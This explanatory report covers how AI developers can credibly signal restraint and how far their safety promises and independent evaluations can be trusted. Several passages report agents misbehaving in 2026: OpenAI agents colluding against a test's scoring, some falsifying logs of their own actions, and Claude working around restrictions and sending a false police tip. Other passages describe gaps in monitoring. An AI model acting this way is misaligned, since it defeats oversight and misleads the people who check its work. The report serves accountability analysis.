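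The size of the cost also matters. In Quek's experiments, for three of the four types of cost, people found a low-cost signal no more convincing than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. With the fourth type, reducible costs, even a small cost made the signal more convincing.

### How large the first step must be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) worked out how rivals who distrust each other could use a small risk to prepare for a large one. He found that reassurance can work if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with simple payoffs, which apply here to two AI developers.

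| What happens | Payoff to a trustworthy developer | Payoff to a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other races | −1 | −1 |

A trustworthy developer has the preferences of a stag hunter, while a cheat prefers to race whatever the other developer does. Each developer knows its own type but not the other's, and thinks the other is trustworthy with probability *t*. They play two rounds. In the first, which might be a short delay, every payoff is multiplied by *s*, the size of the step. The developers choose simultaneously, see each other's choices, and then play the second round for the full payoffs.

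Suppose trustworthy developers hold back in the first round and cheats race. A cheat that pretends to be trustworthy gives up *s* in that round whoever it faces, because it gets *s* instead of 2*s* against a trustworthy rival and −*s* instead of 0 against another cheat. A trustworthy rival will then hold back in the second round, and the cheat can gain 2 by exploiting it. Since the cheat meets such a rival with probability *t*, its average gain in the second round from pretending is 2*t*. A cheat will therefore not pretend if *s* is greater than 2*t*.

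A trustworthy developer that holds back in the first round gains *s* if its rival is trustworthy and loses *s* if it is not, so on average it loses *s*(1 − 2*t*). Holding back also makes it possible for both to hold back in the second round, which is worth 2*t*. The step works when

*s*(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t* < *s*.

This is the separating condition again, with 2*t* as the value of being believed.

| Initial trust (*t*) | Smallest step that a cheat won't copy | Largest step that a trustworthy developer will risk |
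|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Suppose two developers are considering a 20-month pause, the payoffs grow in proportion to its length, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is trustworthy. Their trial delay would have to last between four and five months. An untrustworthy developer would accept a six-week delay for the chance to exploit the 20-month pause, so its rival would learn very little from a trial that short. Even a trustworthy developer would refuse a six-month trial as too risky.

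Kydd emphasised that some workable step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. That is true in this example, but the range of workable steps gets very narrow when trust is low, and real developers would not know the payoffs precisely enough to choose a step within it.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for up to $1 in the second round. Overall, about half the players had the payoffs of a trustworthy actor. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, these players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating revealed little about who was trustworthy. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first round had medium stakes, as the model predicts.

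But cooperation was much rarer than in the model. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate after a middling first step. The experimenters had chosen conditions that favoured the theory. Rival governments, with far more to lose and much less information, would probably cooperate even less often.

### Steps that grow

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a less exact method during the Cold War. In October 1961, he told a Harvard student group that the great powers were geared to respond to each other, and that every move brought a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He thought the same habit could reverse an arms race.

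Osgood called his plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, takes it without waiting for a deal, and follows it with larger ones if the other side responds in kind (Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*). The steps should vary in nature, and each should be small and reversible enough to leave the country secure. The risk in each step should depend on how much the opponent has reciprocated. John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he launched his own initiative towards Moscow in 1963 (Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*).

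A series of steps can reconcile Osgood's advice to begin safely with Kydd's warning that a step can be too safe to mean anything. Suppose trustworthy rivals answer a given step 80% of the time and cheats answer it 40% of the time. Each answer doubles the odds that the rival is trustworthy. A developer that starts at 30% confidence reaches 46% after one answer, 63% after two, 77% after three and 87% after four, which is above the 0.8 threshold in the earlier example. This works only if the developer learns something new from every step. A patient cheat could answer all the small steps and betray its partner at the first large one, so the later steps have to require sacrifices large enough that it would rather stop pretending.

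### Opening up before anyone insists

An AI developer's first move need not be a delay. It could also reveal something that a cheat would want to hide. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the two auditing proposals described earlier, argued in 2024 that developers and governments urgently needed credible ways to show that their AI work is "benign", meaning that it poses no significant danger to third parties. As Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, defines it, outsiders should be highly confident of four things:

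- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal its technology and cause one.
- Its statements about risks and precautions are complete and accurate.
- So are its statements about how people use its technology.
- It is not planning deliberate harm, and outsiders would see signs early enough to act if that changed.

Brundage thought no testing before release had come close to meeting this bar. AI has so many uses that a harmless system can become harmful, and the evidence that would reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. But Brundage expects that if nobody can send a credible signal, companies and militaries will cut corners for fear that others will exploit their caution.

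Several of Brundage's remedies would make disclosure less risky for honest developers. Rivals could share information a little at a time, each waiting for the other to match it. Regulators could require everyone to disclose the same facts, so that no company takes the commercial risk alone. Others would make cheating riskier. An international scheme could pay whistleblowers who expose false claims, such as when a lab shows auditors a carefully chosen model or a country hides a data centre. Brundage concedes that a developer or an army may have to give up flexibility it wants to keep in order to send a decisive signal.

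### When a cheat has more to gain

The argument so far has assumed that being believed is worth the same to both types. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why that may be wrong for powerful AI. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming superiority in AI to threaten their survival, and so give them less reason to attack first. Any American government would want to avoid that war, but an aggressive one would also gain the chance to dominate everyone afterwards, so it would give up more to be believed.

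Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a restrained government and 30 to an aggressive one. If a gesture costs either 15, only the aggressive government will make it. Patell and Guest therefore think sunk and installment costs are poor ways to show restraint. Tied hands are little better, since American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care about its reputation abroad. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose an election before it gained the advantage.

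Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous. But they also note that adversaries may doubt that the United States could gain such an advantage, or that it would abuse it. In that case, even partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

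### Warnings that rivals suspect

A developer could also go first by sharing bad news. If its tests suggest that AI is close to causing a catastrophe, telling a rival might persuade both to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) gives two reasons why this can fail. It assumes two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

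The first result is that both labs wait for too high a risk before they act, because a lab that turns to safety work may fall behind the other. Suppose both would be better off if they acted together at a 10% risk of catastrophe, but each has decided to wait for 40%. A convincing warning that the risk is 25% would then change neither lab's plans, and a warning of 40% or more may come too late to help.

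A lab benefits if its warning frightens a rival into slowing down, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. Disclosing only the most alarming findings makes this suspicion worse. For example, if a lab runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. A rival who sees that alarm and never hears about the other 19 tests can't tell how worried to be.

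In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence for itself. A lab could come close to this condition by sharing its full set of tests, including the reassuring results, so that the rival can repeat them on its own models. An honest lab would give up some secrecy by doing this, but sharing the tests would expose a manipulative lab's exaggerations.

A public disaster might not help either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, predicts that a limited accident would have little decisive effect unless it changed what the players stand to win or lose, for instance by leading regulators to impose liability.

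### The risk of being exploited

Many people object that whoever goes first will lose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Economic models give this objection some support. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs get through the period of AI takeoff in 18 months, and a common rule limiting their research would stretch it to 69 months. Restraint by one lab achieves much less and does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Secrecy adds to the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see a company's internal progress only after a delay, so a company that cheats may build a lasting lead before anyone reacts.

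A first move can test whether a rival would accept a common rule, even if it doesn't slow the race by itself, so Gan's result is not decisive. A developer can run this test at a loss it can survive. Suppose a short delay loses the developer 2 if the rival ignores it and leads to an agreement worth 10 if the rival responds. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above 2/12, or about 17%. By comparison, the rival in the earlier example stood to lose 40 and needed 80% confidence before it delayed. If the other side prefers racing whatever happens, the first mover loses 2 but learns of that preference.

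*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict how often they chose unsafe development. These results suggest that a careful first mover might influence its rival. They also suggest a limit on how large the first move should be, since a developer that falls too far behind may become reckless itself.

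### Safety as advertising

Another objection is that safety gestures sell products. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Some of the company's gestures can be read as either sincere caution or marketing. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it also published a 244-page document about the model, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave up sales, but it also publicized how powerful its technology was.

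A company can profit from a gesture and still send an honest signal, as long as copying the gesture would cost a cheat more than being believed is worth. In the example of the three-month delay, the signal stays honest if the publicity is worth up to 5, but not if it is worth 6. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to gestures that attract few customers and give something useful to rivals or critics. OpenAI's publication of its internal perplexity scores is a better candidate for an honest signal than a delay that coincides with a jump in the share price. The audience also matters. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies and governments may see the same sacrifice differently. For example, a foreign ministry may think little of a six-week pause in training that the company finds painful.

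Advertising can also make a later breach more expensive, because it gives the company a reputation to lose. Suppose exposure would cost the cheat in that example 12 in lost business, and the chance of exposure is one in four. The expected loss is 3, which raises the cheat's cost from 9 to 12, so copying the gesture no longer pays. If the chance of exposure is only one in twenty, the expected loss is 0.6 and the cost rises only to 9.6, so the cheat still profits from copying the gesture and looking as careful as everyone else.

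## Have companies' safety claims and promises held up?

The risk of exposure deters a company only if somebody keeps track of what it said. Several people have tried to do this for AI developers. The better a developer's record of keeping promises, the more reason outsiders have to believe its next one before anyone has checked it.

### Sixteen companies, eight commitments

In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what the models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these promises.

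The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and journalism. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the 16 companies averaged 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies.

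The method's main weakness is that it treats undisclosed work as work not done. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could fulfil the other seven without publishing evidence and score zero on them. A company that did 27 of the 30 things assessed but published evidence of only 16 would score 53%, the same as a company that did only 16 and published evidence of them all. Companies can also reasonably keep some security details private, but at least one company earned each of the security points, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something safely.

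Some scores are too generous. The researchers took company documents at face value and gave full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound to companies that make neither. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. A high score also doesn't show that a commitment changed anything, because the company may have planned to do the same things anyway.

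The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how well companies document their conduct. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Members may behave better, or they may just have more staff to document what they do.

### Grades for practice

A company can keep all its promises and still be dangerous if it promised too little. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judge whether companies' practices are good enough, regardless of what the companies promised. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an F is 0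 and an A is 4.

| Company | Commitments shown by end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01), for Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) |

DeepSeek and Mistral also failed. No company earned more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

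The two exercises rank companies in much the same order, but both depend heavily on what companies say about themselves, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Not responding lowers a company's score here too, because returning the institute's survey is one of the indicators, and four of the nine companies did not return it. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The institute organised that statement, so companies get some credit for agreeing with it. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between editions, but some of that fall may come from the indicators on military work and harmful incidents that the institute had added in the meantime.

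The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This finding rests on a comparison of old and new versions of the companies' published policies, so it doesn't require trusting the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

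### Do the test results support the conclusions?

Most of the leading developers publish test results, but these are only useful if they support the developers' conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on tests for dangerous abilities. The models often seemed to do well on these tests, and the companies usually didn't explain why the results indicated that a model was safe.

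For example, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman reviews the four biology tests that OpenAI reported for its o3 model. The model did so well on one test that OpenAI said it was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion.

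Stein-Perlman questioned Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman thought the company had not tried hard enough to get the model's best performance on at least one test. If so, a low score on that test is weak evidence of what the model cannot do.

None of this shows the claims were false. A model might well beat experts on written questions and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. But the companies needed to make that argument, and they mostly left it out. Stein-Perlman's conclusion is also one analyst's reading of reports from the first half of 2025, before the companies began to rely openly on safeguards.

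Other reviewers have found related problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared company reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, and recommended more openness where reporting remained limited. More recently, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argued that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers make them out to be, partly because models probably recognise the tests. Mowshowitz's complaint about the unstated danger threshold for Mythos 5.2 suggests that the problem Stein-Perlman described has continued since those earlier reports.

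### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

Average scores hide how a promise fails, and a few individual cases show it better.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised share, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". In August 2024 he restated the promise as at least 20% of computing power for "safety efforts across the entire company".

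Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said all along, but it is much easier to satisfy than the original promise, since work on almost any product safeguard could count. The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because if a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it had in 2023 is only about 2% of what it has two years later. Neither version came with figures that outsiders could check.

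Google has a mixed record. It kept its 2023 commitment to develop ways of marking AI-made content, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with strong watermarking. It was slower to publish safety reports, which the companies had also promised for every significant new model they released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short report 22 days later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaching a similar pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google's explanation has some merit, but a reporting duty achieves very little if a company can avoid it by calling a public release an experiment.

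xAI also signed the Seoul pledge, under which companies were to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft on the day the summit opened. The draft covered only unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The new deadline passed in May without public comment from the company, and the finished framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late. This is the clearest miss of the four, largely because xAI had named a date.

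Anthropic has kept parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' abilities, and rewritten other parts. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold for weapons, so it turned on the stricter protections the policy required. But it had narrowed the matching security standard shortly before, so that it no longer covered threats from some insiders.

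The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. That promise dated from the first version, published in September 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. The institute's reviewers want the change reversed. Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run although no promise required it to, so both the old promise and its removal were poor guides to the company's conduct.

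xAI missed a deadline, but Anthropic changed its rule before the rule could bind, and OpenAI changed what its number meant. Rewriting is more honest than quietly breaking a promise, and Anthropic published its reasons. It also means that a count of broken promises will make companies look more reliable than they are. If a company may rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes too expensive, all that outsiders can really count on is being told. Rivals could use even that, provided the notice arrives before the company acts, which California's law does not require.

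Four companies are far too few to estimate how often companies keep such promises, but their records suggest that outsiders should put more trust in promises that are easy to keep or due soon. The promises that changed were hard to keep and open-ended, such as committing a share of all computing power or pausing for an unknown length of time.

### First accounts and later ones

Companies also make safety claims after something has gone wrong, when they know more about it than anyone else and have the most reason to play it down. Two companies' first statements about the 2026 incidents can be compared with what came out later.

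OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July and explained in early August how its agents had coordinated with one another, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). At Black Hat, a security conference, it also described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's full technical report followed in late August.

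METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside account published the same week, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale, so logs may not be fully reliable evidence for safety claims.

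OpenAI's first account was incomplete, but nothing in METR's findings shows that it was dishonest. The event was complicated enough that honest people could easily misunderstand it. METR's own investigators thought a label they kept seeing in the messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI had also let the investigators in early. One of them writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that their work began a week before the Black Hat talk.

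The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. When METR objected that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied more. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

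OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover. The scope left out the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own inquiry and its planned remedies. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report either. Outsiders therefore have good evidence about how the agents behaved in one week of July, but hardly any about how candid OpenAI was or whether its remedies will work. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls during editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

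Anthropic's account of its incidents grew in a similar way. In August it described the July incidents and the monitoring failures that had allowed them. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

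In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so the harm was probably small, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip predated Anthropic's August post, which suggests that the company did not yet know the extent of the problem when it wrote the post. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing case that outsiders might never have traced to it, but the delay is a reason to doubt that its monitoring would catch something worse in time.

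In both cases, the later account described a larger problem than the first. Two companies in one year don't establish a rule, and a revision that made an incident look smaller would attract less attention. Still, it seems sensible to assume that an accident was at least as serious as the developer first reported. A company's assurance that nothing else went wrong deserves more doubt than its description of what did, because the assurance depends on how thoroughly the company has searched. OpenAI gave such an assurance in October, when it said it had found nothing comparable to the July attack.

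### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after these incidents, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that the accord closely follows the 2023 commitments. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the earlier commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration had already recognised that voluntary pledges would not be enough.

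The signatories describe four layers of protection. A company monitors its models with internal controls, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The outside auditor is an advance on 2023, when, as Wang and colleagues complained, nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

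The pact's wording is much weaker than its design. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, criticizes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could ever show such a statement to be false, since even a company that did nothing could still believe that it should. By Martin's reading, the firm word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

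Martin is slightly too harsh. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signatories calling the controls and audits critical and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a promise about their own conduct, and it covers all four layers. But most of what they promised is too vague for anyone to prove a breach. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists many of the gaps.

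| Undertaking | What would show a breach | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust" internal controls | Very little short of having none | What counts as robust |
| An internal team to check them | No such team exists | Whether it can overrule anyone |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | The company has hired nobody | Who counts as independent, what they test, and whether the public sees the results |
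| An independent board committee | No such committee exists | What it must do about a serious finding |
| Regular meetings on standards | The companies stop meeting | How often is "regularly" |

An outsider could therefore tell if a company ignored the accord completely, but not if it complied badly. Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. The wording The Tribune quotes for the third layer is looser, requiring only that a company "partner with" an auditor or evaluator.

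Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalties. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company under existing law for breaking its promises, because they are public. The FTC would find it far easier to act against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor than against one whose auditor was too friendly.

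On 3 December the White House added deadlines, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. The phrase "will aim to" repeats the earlier problem, because a company whose committee never meets can still say that it aimed to hold the meeting.

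The companies will probably meet the December deadline, the accord's first real test. But a careless company can hire an auditor as easily as a careful one, so meeting the deadline will be little evidence of care. A company would provide better evidence by naming its auditor, publishing the terms of access and letting the auditor release unfavourable findings.

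## Are evaluators and employees free to report what they find?

A signatory of the White House accord can meet the December deadline by hiring any auditor it likes, on terms that nobody else has seen. Outsiders who rely on an evaluator's findings are trusting the evaluator instead of the developer, and they need some reason to do so. Even an honest evaluator is of limited use if the developer decides what it may examine and publish. Employees often know more than any evaluator, but they may stay quiet to keep their jobs.

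### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. According to CNA, they have company computers and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

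Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. Withholding the first two is ordinary and probably does little harm. Withholding details of the architecture could matter more. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example, METR might struggle to explain the problem or even to notice it.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may tell readers what kind of material was redacted and whether it agrees with the decision, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself. If Anthropic removed an embarrassing incident by calling it confidential, readers wouldn't learn what had happened, but METR could tell them that it objected, so misusing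 the right to redact would hurt Anthropic.

Other evaluators get weaker terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, with redactions they may dispute | None named |
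| Third | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Until then, a favourable review from the first tier is fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked publication of an unfavourable one.

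Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because banks don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Anthropic does require its evaluators to be independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists owning shares in the developer and receiving funding from it as examples of what would disqualify an evaluator.

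### Bargaining over publication

Ten days before the announcement, the terms looked likely to be worse. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

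Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, while it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It added that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

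OpenAI's description doesn't fit every recent case. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions and expect more openness next time.

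The companies do have secrets to protect. METR has worked with five large developers, and an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods could, even unintentionally, help another. The measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If such a ban covered whole organisations, it would protect secrets but leave each organisation dependent on the goodwill of a single company. METR doesn't seem to face such a ban, since it now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

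METR published its proposed terms the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions and any limits on its access. For experiments on unreleased models, it would ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code. In September, evaluators had issued minimum conditions in an open letter, which also asks for protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

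No law settles these terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose a common way to describe kinds and levels of access. Without one, each developer can call its arrangement "deep" or "employee-like", and readers have to study the details to find out what the label means.

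### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms of these agreements at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
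| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

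This is useful work on questions nobody could answer by testing a public product. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that no model has tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. OpenAI has agreed not to demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. It may still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how that affects what readers can judge.

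The rules on talking to staff are more worrying. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that it declined. But if the engineer is not on the approved list and contacts Apollo first, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The engineer therefore could not discuss the warning in any detail until the company knew about the conversation.

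Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the American public radio network NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. That is true, but that standard would rule out almost any voluntary arrangement, including Anthropic's.

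Mowshowitz's more specific criticism is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is where outsiders have the least evidence. He welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are good choices, but doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to evaluate a possible buyer.

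### What METR has published

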